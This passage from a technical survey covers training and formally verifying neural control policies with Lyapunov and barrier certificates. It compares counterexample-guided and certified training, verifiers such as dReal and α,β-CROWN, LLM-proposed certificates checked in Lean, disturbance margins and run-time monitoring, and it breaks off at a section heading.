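The usual remedy is to start from a policy that already works near the goal. Engineers linearise the dynamics there and compute a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the policy u = −Kx that minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time. The matrix Q penalises distance from the goal, and R penalises control effort.

Q and R are weights in a hand-written cost function, so this step brings back a small but much more forgiving version of the reward-design problem. For the one-state system, the solution is K = 1 + √(1 + Q/R), which gives 2.05 for Q = 1 and R = 10, 2.41 for equal weights and 4.32 for R = 0.1. K is above 2 for any positive weights, so every choice stabilizes the system. The same holds for linear systems generally if Q and R are positive definite and some linear policy can stabilize the system. Badly chosen LQR weights give a sluggish or aggressive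 starting point that training can still change, unlike a badly chosen collision penalty, which can make crashing optimal.

The guarantee covers only the linear approximation. Far from the goal, or where the motors reach their limits, the LQR policy may fail, and its weights, Q and R, then affect how much training still has to correct. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use Q = I and R = 10 for both of their test systems and don't report results for other values. Setting Q = I is more a convention than a design decision. It penalizes an angle error of one radian as much as a speed of one radian per second.

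Methods differ in how long they keep the linear controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy network to imitate it, then let further training change the network freely. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, first train both the policy and the certificate to match LQR solutions. Pauli and Barreau keep the linear controller permanently. Their policy is −Kx plus a correction that switches on only where −Kx doesn't make V fall fast enough. Near the goal, the correction shrinks with the square of the distance, so the linear part dominates. Pauli and Barreau prove that this makes the system stable close to the goal whatever certificate the network learns, though stability further out still depends on training.

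### Training on counterexamples

The simplest training set is a batch of random states, as in Jin and colleagues' method. Once the networks satisfy the inequalities nearly everywhere, this approach wastes most of its samples. Counterexample-guided training, as in Chang and colleagues' method, concentrates on the states where the networks still violate them.

Gradient ascent on the state, with the networks fixed, is the search that takes the least computation. In the earlier braking-cart example, one training step left the policy at u = 0.29v and the certificate at B = 0.304v² − d. This pair violates the barrier condition by v − 0.146v² − 0.1d. At the training sample, 10 metres from the wall at 6 m/s, that is −0.25, so the loss is zero. But the violation increases from there towards lower speeds and shorter distances. A single ascent step of size 1 finds a nearby counterexample at 5.25 m/s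 and 9.9 metres, where the violation is +0.24.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli run such a search every ten epochs. They start from fresh random states, move any state that leaves the training region back to its edge, and add the violations they find to a buffer. The networks then train on the new counterexamples and a random sample of older points. When the loop ends, a verifier checks the whole region. Any further counterexamples it finds stay in the training set for all later rounds.

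Gradient ascent can miss violations, so some methods rely more on the verifier. *Hyperlyve* (2026) puts an exact verifier inside the training loop. The verifier returns only true counterexamples and ends training as soon as none remain. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines random seed samples, three heuristic searches and a solver. By contrast, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses fast searches during training to avoid the compute-intensive solvers that earlier methods needed.

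With counterexamples, the designer does not have to decide where to sample densely, but must still choose settings for the search, such as the step size, the number of steps, how often to search and how many old points to keep. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* lists seven further numbers as inputs to its algorithm, including a margin, two penalty parameters and the radius of a small zone around the goal that the solver ignores.

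The method also depends heavily on the initial policy and certificate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that it can only refine a policy and certificate that already nearly work. If they start out poor, new counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them.

### Growing the training region

A person also has to choose the region in which to impose the inequalities, usually a box with a limit on each state variable. A box that is too small restricts what the certificate can cover. Suppose a cart on a track can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and the box allows positions within 1 metre of the goal and speeds up to 1 m/s. A cart that is 0.8 metres from the goal and moving away at 1 m/s needs half a metre to stop, so it leaves the box under any policy. It could still turn round and reach the goal,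 but the certificate can't cover this trajectory because the inequalities apply only inside the box.

A very large box includes states from which no policy can recover, so some violations are unavoidable. Random samples from it also rarely land in the region of attraction. In Li and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the final region occupies less than 1% of the box.

Their solution is to start with a small box and enlarge it during training. This requires a running estimate of the region of attraction, which an ordinary Lyapunov function doesn't provide. Its values show which way is downhill but don't mark the edge of the region. Li and colleagues use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a function W with these properties on a set A:

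- W is 0 at the goal and between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A
- W approaches 1 at the edge of A, or far from the goal if A has no edge
- ∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)), where Ψ is positive away from the goal

If such a W exists, A is exactly the region of attraction. One way to construct W is to add up a power of the distance from the goal along the whole trajectory, then compress the total into the range 0 to 1 with tanh. A trajectory that never converges has an infinite total, so W is 1 at its starting point.

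For example, the system x' = −x + x³ converges to 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1. With the squared distance, W = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1. A network that has learned W shows how close a state is to the edge of that interval.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues draw one batch of states from inside the current estimate and another from where the network's output is close to 1. States inside the region teach the policy to converge, while states near the edge show it where the region could grow. The loss has five terms:

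- the certificate should be close to 0 at the goal
- it should satisfy Zubov's equation
- it should match the distance total from a short simulation
- the policy should make it fall
- it should be close to 1 on the edge of a box twice the size of the current one

Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so the algorithm simulates about 50 one-millisecond steps and uses the network's own estimate for the rest, much as reinforcement learning estimates long-term returns. At regular intervals, it simulates longer trajectories from inside the estimated region, resizes the box to contain those that converge, and enlarges it by a fixed factor.

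The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training, with penalties that keep the certificate's overall shape from changing much.

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter on the cart-pole and a planar drone. Every run failed when they replaced the Zubov-based sampling with random sampling, or when they used counterexample-guided training without the first stage. With only the first stage, every sampled trajectory converged, but gradient search found violations in every run. With the full method, the search found no violations in any run on either system, and the verifier proved the cart-pole result. The test didn't include an LQR start followed by counterexample training in a growing box, so it doesn't show that the first stage is better than a good linear start.

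The table compares the average size of the resulting regions with the best result from up to three earlier methods. A region's volume grows quickly with the number of states, so the fifth column gives the equivalent growth along each axis.

| System | States | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues | Growth per axis | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a track | 2 | 130 | 303 | 1.5× | Proof |
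| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 2.5× | Proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | 2.3× | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 4.3× | Proof |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | 2.7× | Gradient search |
| Planar drone | 6 | 45 | 6,640,000 | 7.3× | Gradient search |

Li and colleagues describe their regions as 5 to 150,000 times larger than the baselines', although the region for the cart on a track was only 2.3 times larger. The 150,000 figure comes from the planar drone, where a search found no counterexamples but the verifier couldn't verify the full region. It proved only that trajectories can't leave a smaller set inside that region. The size of the drone's region also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.67 million.

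Much of the gain comes from the larger box. The drone's box grew from 0.3 metres either side of the goal to at least 12 metres, and its limit on rotation speed rose from 1.2 to 88.8 radians per second. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which supplies one of the baselines, used a fixed box with a volume of about 5,400 for the same drone. Even a certificate for that whole box would cover less than a thousandth of the volume that Li and colleagues report.

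Growing the box largely removes one tuned parameter. Li and colleagues chose most of their starting boxes fairly arbitrarily, and the method doesn't need an LQR policy. But the method adds other choices. They warn that the weights of the five loss terms need care, even though their algorithm adjusts them during training. The boundary and goal terms work better with high weights, and the Zubov equation term with a low one. The simulation's time step also matters, because a step that is too coarse can make a converging trajectory appear to diverge, and the box then doesn't grow.

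In 12 dimensions, the first stage still produced a policy for a full 3D drone, and more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but the second stage couldn't remove all the counterexamples.

### Certificates that are positive by construction

In the one-state example, training failed because p could shrink to zero. If the network's structure keeps p above a fixed positive number, the certificate can't go flat, and gradient descent continues to reduce s until the policy is stable.

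Several network designs provide this. An input-convex network has non-negative weights between its hidden layers, which makes its output h a convex function of the state. The certificate V = ReLU(h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖² is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Its level sets are also convex, which is a limitation if the region of attraction isn't. Pauli and Barreau use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. Its inner network has the lower bound μ described earlier and an upper bound ν, so no two outputs can be more than ν times as far apart as their inputs. The level sets needn't be convex, but no point on a level set's edge can be more than ν/μ times as far from the goal as any other point on that edge. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) instead multiplies the state by a network-computed matrix that is always positive definite.

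With such a certificate, the loss no longer needs a term for positivity, which leaves only the decrease condition and its margin. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's loss, the positivity term has three parameters: a weight, a minimum slope for V, and the distance at which the slope requirement levels off.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six kinds of certificate on a pendulum and on a car that follows a circular path. Training had three phases:

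1. The policy imitates the LQR controller for 1,000 epochs.
2. The certificate trains for 500 epochs with the policy fixed.
3. Both train together for 500 epochs, and a verifier checks the result. If the check fails, this phase repeats.

Each policy had 177 parameters and each neural certificate had between 321 and 342. The table shows the average certified region over five runs, counting failed runs as zero.

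| Certificate | Positive by construction | Region, pendulum | Region, path tracking | Rounds of phase 3, pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | Yes | 132 | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic function | Yes | 60 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Input-convex, absolute-value term | Yes | 50 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary network | No | 40 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Input-convex, squared term | Yes | 34 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary network, absolute-value term | Yes | 25 | 7.4 | 9.4 |

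Control over the shape of V probably matters more than its sign. The two best certificates, the PLNet and a plain quadratic function that isn't a neural network, are the ones with both a lower and an upper quadratic bound. An ordinary network with an added absolute-value term is positive by construction, yet it had the smallest average region on both systems. The ranking of the other four certificates is uncertain because each had five runs, with large variation between them.

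Ledesma Martin and Pauli then kept the trained networks and verified successive rings outside the training box. This enlarged the PLNet's average region to 821 on the pendulum, compared with 324 for the quadratic function. On path tracking, the quadratic function had the larger region, at 56 compared with 24 for the PLNet. This expansion can make up for a training box that was too small without retraining, but it works only as far out as the networks happen to satisfy the condition.

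The PLNet's bounds are tuned parameters. In a further test with one random seed, Ledesma Martin and Pauli held μ at 0.5 and varied ν.

| ν | Region, pendulum | Region after expansion, pendulum | Region, path tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 1,511 | 15.3 |
| 2 (default) | 147 | 558 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 97 | 494 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 84 | 464 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 64 | 232 | 10.4 |

The certified region is the largest level set that fits inside the box. A long, thin level set touches the edge early, so rounder ones tend to cover more area. A low ν forces the level sets to be round. But if the bounds are too tight, the network may be unable to represent any valid certificate. The PLNet removes three parameters from the loss and adds essentially one, the ratio ν/μ. On the pendulum, varying this ratio changed the certified area by a factor of four.

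Wei and colleagues design their networks to limit only how steep the certificate and the policy can be, mainly to make verification faster. The requirement that the certificate be positive remains in the loss. Their method also allows for disturbances, and it has nine parameters besides the two steepness limits and the length of training.

### Putting verified bounds into the loss

Counterexample-guided training can produce a certificate that is valid but very hard to verify. The training loss measures violations at single states, while a verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole cell. That bound can be positive even if every state in the cell satisfies the inequality. Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss, as Kong and colleagues do with the cells described earlier.

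Shi and colleagues were the first to use it for Lyapunov-stable neural policies. They also divide the box into cells, and after every epoch the algorithm splits in two each cell whose bound is still positive, along the axis that gives the lowest loss. Easy parts of the region stay in large cells, so the computation concentrates on the hard parts. The loss also includes a lightly weighted penalty for the worst violation that gradient ascent can find in each cell. At the end of training, between 94% and almost 100% of the cells were proved, and the verifier split the rest until it had proved them all.

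On the planar drone, the certified region was 16 times as large as Yang and colleagues'. On a harder version, in which the policy estimates the drone's state from sensor readings, it was 164 times as large. Training time rose from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours on the first version and from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours on the second, but faster verification made up for most or all of the increase.

A loss that only penalizes violations can be trivially minimized by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore set a target for the share of the box that the region should cover, and add a penalty when it covers less. Once the region reaches the target, the penalty is zero and no longer interferes with satisfying the inequalities. This avoids a weakness of Chang and colleagues' method, in which the term that encourages a larger region always applies.

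That target share is the only parameter Shi and colleagues tune for each system. They set it as high as training allows, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and path-tracking tasks and 0.1 for the others. They keep all other weights, margins and learning rates the same across systems. Of these methods, theirs most clearly reduces tuning, because the one remaining parameter has a plain meaning and an obvious direction to search in.

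The box is still chosen by hand, and the result depends on chance. Li and colleagues took their box from earlier work and ran the method five times per system. It succeeded once on the cart-pole and twice on a pendulum with a weak motor. Two members of the team had also worked on the method, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the failures.

Several of these papers use the same pendulum with the same strong motor, which allows a rough comparison between them.

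| Method | Training box (angle, speed) | Certified region |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic certificate (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | ±12, ±12 | 60, or 324 after expansion |
| PLNet (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | ±12, ±12 | 132, or 821 after expansion |
| Counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | ±12, ±12 | 239 |
| Certified training (Shi and colleagues) | ±12, ±12 | 505 |
| Growing box (Li and colleagues) | grows to about ±30, ±120 | 2,947 |

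Certified training had already covered 88% of the fixed box's area of 576, so only a larger box could add much more. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues treat time as continuous while the others use steps of 0.05 seconds, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli require the whole level set to fit inside the box, whereas Shi and colleagues let the box cut it off. The areas also overstate the practical gain, because angles that differ by a full turn are the same physical position, and a range of ±30 radians covers each position nearly ten times.

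No published method in this group combines a growing box with verified bounds in the loss, although the two address different limits. The obstacle may be the number of cells, which grew from about 46,000 to 29 million in Shi and colleagues' training set for the six-state drone, even with a fixed box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by some of the same authors, recommends certified training over counterexamples alone because it targets the condition the verifier will check.

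Verified bounds have also been applied to other certificates. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* uses them for contraction metrics, for which the designer chooses a convergence rate and lower and upper bounds on the metric. The method can check a whole cell at once by testing 2ⁿ corner cases for n states, which is 64 for six states but about a million for 20. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train policies together with a flat-sided set that trajectories can't leave. Such a set proves safety if it contains no unsafe states, and the condition for trajectories to stay inside is simple enough that the method scales to more than 50 states.

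## Checking a learned certificate over every state

A verifier takes the trained networks, the equations of the dynamics and a region of states, and tries to prove that each inequality holds throughout the region. Researchers mainly use four methods: grids with a Lipschitz bound, satisfiability solvers, mixed-integer programming and linear bound propagation. The methods differ in which networks and dynamics they can handle, and in how quickly the computation grows with the number of states.

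### Grids with a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Suppose a function h with Lipschitz constant L must be negative throughout a region, and every state in the region is within a distance τ of some grid point. If h is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative throughout the region.

The engineer supplies the networks, the dynamics and L, and the algorithm evaluates h at each grid point. The output is either a proof or a list of points where the margin is too small. Those points may be real violations, or the grid may be too coarse.

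A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At a million points per second, checking them all takes 0.01 seconds in two dimensions and more than eleven days in six. Even the six-dimensional grid isn't especially fine, because if each state variable runs from −1 to 1, some states are 0.024 away from the nearest grid point. With L = 10, the inequality therefore has to hold at the grid points with a margin of 0.24.

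Finding a good value for L is also hard. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a quick upper bound, but this bound is often much larger than the true constant. If L is ten times too large, the grid needs 100 times as many points in two dimensions and a million times as many in six.

### A check with 500 points

Jin and colleagues use this method to check their certificates after training. They evaluate each inequality at 500 points per set and require a margin of 0.0001 in place of Lτ. Their drone has six state variables, so a regular grid of 500 points would have fewer than three points per axis, and some states would be 0.87 away from the nearest point. At that distance, the check is valid only if L is at most about 0.000115.

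With an L that small, the expression being checked could change by at most 0.0006 between opposite corners of the box. Realistic certificates are far steeper. For example, B = ‖x‖² − 0.5 separates the drone's starting set from its unsafe set, and its slope is 1.8 at the inner edge of the unsafe set. Scaling B down would reduce its slope and margin by the same factor. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.0001, the grid would need about 2 × 10²⁶ points.

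Jin and colleagues report that tolerances from 0.1 to 0.00001 all led to the same learned functions. But a valid check requires a tolerance of at least L times the spacing.

The check is too coarse even for the two-state pendulum, where it would require an L of about 0.0004 or less. This explains how the check could pass the published pendulum policy, which has no valid barrier function. The drone's certificate may still be correct, but checking 500 points can't prove it.

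### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. To verify a certificate, the engineer writes a formula that describes a violation, such as "x is in the region and V does not fall at x". If the solver proves that no such x exists, it returns "unsat", and the certificate's condition holds everywhere in the region. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample.

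Solvers such as Z3 work exactly on polynomials but don't support cosines. dReal, the usual choice for neural certificates, supports both polynomials and cosines. It splits the region into boxes and discards those that can't contain a violation, using interval arithmetic, which computes the range of an expression from the ranges of its variables. If dReal still can't discard a box after splitting it down to a very small size, it returns "δ-sat", which means that a violation exists if the formula is loosened by a small amount δ. As Cao and colleagues stress, this answer neither proves nor refutes the certificate.

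Near the goal, dReal can return δ-sat even for a perfect certificate. For example, if x' = −x and V = x², then V falls at a rate of 2x². With δ = 0.001, every state within about 0.022 of the goal satisfies the loosened formula, because V falls at a rate below 0.001 there. Engineers therefore usually exclude a small ball around the goal from the region.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables, and interval arithmetic becomes less precise with every layer of the network. Li and colleagues add in their tutorial that these solvers make little use of graphics processors, which could work on many boxes at once.

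### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so a solver for linear problems can handle it exactly once it knows which piece applies. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A variable b, which can only be 0 or 1, describes its output y:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ ub
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

These constraints force y to be 0 when b = 0 and to equal z when b = 1. The engineer writes constraints like these for every neuron and uses a solver to find the state with the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the inequality holds everywhere. Otherwise, the solver returns the worst counterexample.

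For instance, suppose the margin in an inequality is F(x) = max(x, 0) − 0.5x + 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. With b = 1, x is at least 0 and F = 0.5x + 0.1. With b = 0, x is at most 0 and F = −0.5x + 0.1. The minimum of F is 0.1 in both cases, so the inequality holds.

Each neuron gives two cases, so a network with k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations to check. Solvers rule out most combinations early, but they still fail on large networks. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so sines and products of state variables need approximations with proven error bounds.

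Other exact methods for ReLU networks go through the linear pieces directly. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports timings for one of these, SEEV, on barrier functions for a satellite with six states. SEEV took 50 seconds for a network with 2 hidden layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds with 4 layers. With 8 layers of 16 neurons, it hadn't finished after two hours. On a larger network, it found a violation in 6 seconds, since one bad state is enough to reject a certificate.

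### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation gives up some precision for speed. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it:

αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation.

In the example above, the lower line with α = 0 gives F ≥ −0.5x + 0.1. This bound drops to −0.4 at x = 1, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the interval at zero fixes this, because the ReLU is exactly 0 from −1 to 0 and exactly x from 0 to 1. The bound is then 0.1 on both halves, which proves the inequality. Choosing a better line also works. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1 without any splitting.

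For a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards from the output to the state, replacing each activation with a line. Where the network multiplies a ReLU by a negative weight, a lower bound on the output uses the upper line. This produces a single linear function of the state that is never above F in the box, and its minimum over the box is always at a corner. Interval arithmetic can't cancel terms this way because it doesn't track that they depend on the same x.

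The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It takes a box of states and an expression built from standard operations, which can include the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. As Li and colleagues describe, it usually starts by looking for counterexamples with gradient search, then computes one bound for the whole box. If neither step settles the question, it starts branch-and-bound, which splits every unproved box in two and bounds the halves. It can split along the longest edge or the edge where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown".

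A certificate's inequalities only have to hold inside a level set, where V is at most c, but the verifier works on boxes. The engineer therefore has it prove that at every state in the box, either V is above c or V falls. In continuous time, the condition that V falls contains the gradient of V, so the verifier also has to bound the network's derivatives.

Those derivatives are multiplied by the dynamics, and products are hard to bound with linear functions. The gap between a product of two variables and its linear bound is proportional to the product of the box's two edge lengths, so halving both edges cuts the gap to a quarter. But halving every edge splits one box into 4 in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve.

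### Speed and size

Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time Lyapunov functions and compared it with dReal on the policies they had trained with a growing box.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 9,966× |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 434× |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 406× |
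| Cart on a track | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120× |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39× |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30× |
| Cart-pole | 4 | No answer | 76,443 s | – |

They describe the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest in the table is 30 times. All these comparisons use systems with two states. Going from two states to four raised the new verifier's time from about 4 seconds to 21 hours. For the planar drone, which has six states, it took 58 hours and proved only that trajectories can't leave one small level set.

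Li and colleagues' verifier is fast partly because, when it finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it adjusts the level set and keeps everything it has already proved. Earlier methods searched for the largest provable level set by bisection, which required a new verification for each guess.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains for barrier functions. The method splits the region into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes, and bounds the dynamics with a Taylor expansion plus a proven limit on its error. dReal finished only two of the four benchmarks the researchers gave it, in 635 and 1,820 seconds. The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on those two, more than 300 times faster. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256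 and 128 neurons in under two and a half minutes.

Their largest system was a cart-pole with four state variables. Each of their six benchmarks took at most 36 minutes on a desktop graphics card with 6 GB of memory, though the slowest needed about three million regions. These times aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' 21 hours, because the networks, regions and inequalities all differ.

The size of system that can be verified depends heavily on the kind of certificate. Shi and colleagues fully verified their six-state drone in discrete time, where the condition compares V before and after a step and doesn't need its gradient. Harapanahalli and Coogan used flat-sided sets, which have a simpler condition, and reached more than 50 states. The training method also affects verification time. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a planar-drone policy produced by certified training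 took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

### Certificates from language models

LLM2Cert, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the difficulty of verifying a neural network by using a formula as the certificate. A language model proposes this formula and, if one is needed, a formula for the policy. After a quick test on sampled states, LLM2Cert turns each inequality into a separate statement to prove and sends it to an SMT solver or to Lean. If the solver times out or returns δ-sat, LLM2Cert sends that statement to Lean too.

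In Lean, the language model writes a proof and a small trusted program checks it. If the proof fails, the model receives the error message and can revise the proof, but not the statement being proved, up to six times. If a certificate fails, the model receives the counterexample or the unfinished proof and proposes another certificate, up to a limit of five.

One of their examples has two states, and the model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 (with the sign changed to match the convention here). The SMT solvers proved that the inputs stay within their limits and that B has the right sign on the starting and unsafe sets. They couldn't prove that B falls on the boundary, the circle where x₁² + x₂² = 1, because the dynamics contain a cosine. There, the rate at which B falls is

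2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Lean accepted a short proof on the third attempt. On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7 and the fourth is never negative, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.3. dReal supports cosines, but it requires finite limits on every variable, and the problem as stated had none. It could probably have proved this case if the problem had included the fact that both coordinates on the circle lie between −1 and 1.

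LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. Cao and colleagues then tried each verifier separately on the 81 successful certificates.

| Verifier | Polynomial systems proved | Average time | Other systems proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 of 41 | 1.7 s | 18 of 40 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 512 s | 34 of 40 | 638 s |
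| SMT, then Lean where needed | 41 of 41 | 2.5 s | 40 of 40 | 239 s |

The last row is perfect by construction, since these are the certificates that the combined system had already proved. In the other rows, the two verifiers fail on different problems. The SMT solvers left 22 certificates unproved, and raising the time limit per statement from 30 seconds to 15 minutes only increased the number they proved from 58 to 59.

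Five earlier systems together verified 19 of the 51 benchmarks that at least one of them supports, each by its own standard. When Cao and colleagues required proofs of the exact conditions, without the usual shortcuts of a gap around the goal or a δ, only 11 of the 19 passed. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 under the same conditions.

Most of the 105 systems come from published papers, so the language model's training data may have included certificates for some of them. LLM2Cert found verified certificates for 66 of the 80 published systems, 7 of 11 extended versions and 8 of 14 new systems. The new systems also have more states, so their lower rate doesn't show how much the results depend on memorization. LLM2Cert doesn't optimize for a large certified region, which is a major focus of neural methods.

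### What a proof leaves out

A proof that leaves out a region around the goal doesn't establish convergence to the goal itself. Li and colleagues leave out a small level set, V ≤ c₁, instead of a ball or a box. They can then prove that every trajectory from the larger region enters this set in finite time and never leaves it. That is often enough in practice, as long as the set is small. A drone, for example, might hover within a centimetre of the target rather than exactly on it.

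The proof also assumes that the model is correct. The braking cart's certificate, B = v²/4 − d, assumes that the brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s². At 6 m/s and 9.5 metres from the wall, B is −0.5, so the state counts as safe. If worn brakes slow the cart at only 1.8 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the cart is 9.3 metres from the wall and moving at 6.2 m/s, but its sensor reads 6, then B appears to be −0.3 when it is actually 0.31. The policy also reacts to the wrong speed, so the real closed-loop system isn't the one in the proof.

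The proof covers only states inside the region. If a box falls onto the track 8 metres ahead of the cart, the cart instantly goes from a safe state to one with B = 1. The model doesn't include falling boxes, so the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

Even inside the region, the proof may not cover the policy the machine runs. Vertovec and colleagues prove that at every state in the safe set, some permitted input satisfies the barrier condition. The machine is safe only if its controller picks such an input, for example by solving the quadratic programme described earlier. LLM2Cert instead verifies a specific policy.

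### Margins for errors and noise

If the engineer knows how large the errors can be, the proof can cover all of them. For brakes that deliver at least 1.8 m/s² and a speed sensor that reads at most 0.2 m/s too low, a safe choice is B = (v + 0.2)²/3.6 − d, where v is the measured speed. At a reading of 6 m/s, the cart then has to stay 10.7 metres from the wall instead of 9. The error limits are tuned parameters, but an engineer can measure them. The guarantee doesn't cover the real machine if they are too small, and there may be no valid certificate if they are too large.

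The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a general version for systems that move in discrete steps. The verifier has to show that, for every state x in the level set V ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance w,

V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds a limit b. It also has to show that no step leaves the box. If b/κ is at most ρ, the system never leaves the level set. For example, with κ = 0.1, b = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, a state on the edge moves to one where V is at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. This proves that the system stays in the set but not that it converges to the goal. The disturbances also count as extra dimensions for the verifier, so six states and two disturbances make an eight-dimensional problem.

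Planning for the worst disturbance at every step can be far too cautious when large disturbances are rare. If the engineer knows how likely they are, a certificate can limit the probability of failure instead. It does this with a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. The function V must satisfy four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
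- V(x) ≤ p at every starting state
- the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x), at every state that isn't unsafe

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most p. For example, if V starts at 0.05 and doesn't rise on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 1.

For example, suppose a drone starts five steps from a wall. At each step, a gust pushes it one step towards the wall with probability ¼, and otherwise it moves one step away. If x is the net number of steps it has moved towards the wall, V = 3ˣ⁻⁵ meets all four conditions. Its expected next value is ¼ · 3V + ¾ · V/3 = V. At the start, V is 1/243, so the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most about 0.4%. No certificate could prove complete safety, because gusts at each of the first five steps would push the drone into the wall.

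Random disturbances, as in Kong and colleagues' joint training, make verification harder because the verifier must bound an average over the noise at every state. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) point out in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* that such methods assume complete knowledge of how the noise behaves.

### Monitoring at run time

A machine visits only a tiny part of its state space, so another option is to check the certificate along the machine's trajectory as it runs. Henzinger and colleagues compare how many grid points each check needs. If L/c points are enough to check one axis to a precision of c, checking the whole region takes about (L/c)ᵈ points in d dimensions, while checking a single trajectory takes about L/c. At 100 points per axis, a six-dimensional region takes about 10¹² points and a trajectory about 100.

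The future trajectory is unknown, so the monitor computes a set that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. This requires the model and the limits on the inputs, but not the policy. If the set touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby part of the certificate's boundary, where B = 0, and verifies the conditions there. If the conditions fail, it raises an alarm and a backup controller can take over. To raise the alarm in time, the monitor must finish each check within one sampling interval and look ahead by two intervals plus the time the backup needs. For a vehicle that takes 3 seconds to stop and samples every 0.1 seconds, that is 3.2 seconds.

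On the satellite, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. It found violations in the network that SEEV could not verify in two hours. It flagged 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A longer horizon gives an earlier warning, but it also includes more states that the satellite would never have visited.

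Monitoring can't show before deployment that a policy is safe. It also relies on a backup that works from whatever state the machine is in when the alarm goes off, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a machine already close to the boundary may not have enough time left for the backup to act. The monitor's predictions come from a model too, so a large enough model error can make it fail.

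### Repairing a failed certificate

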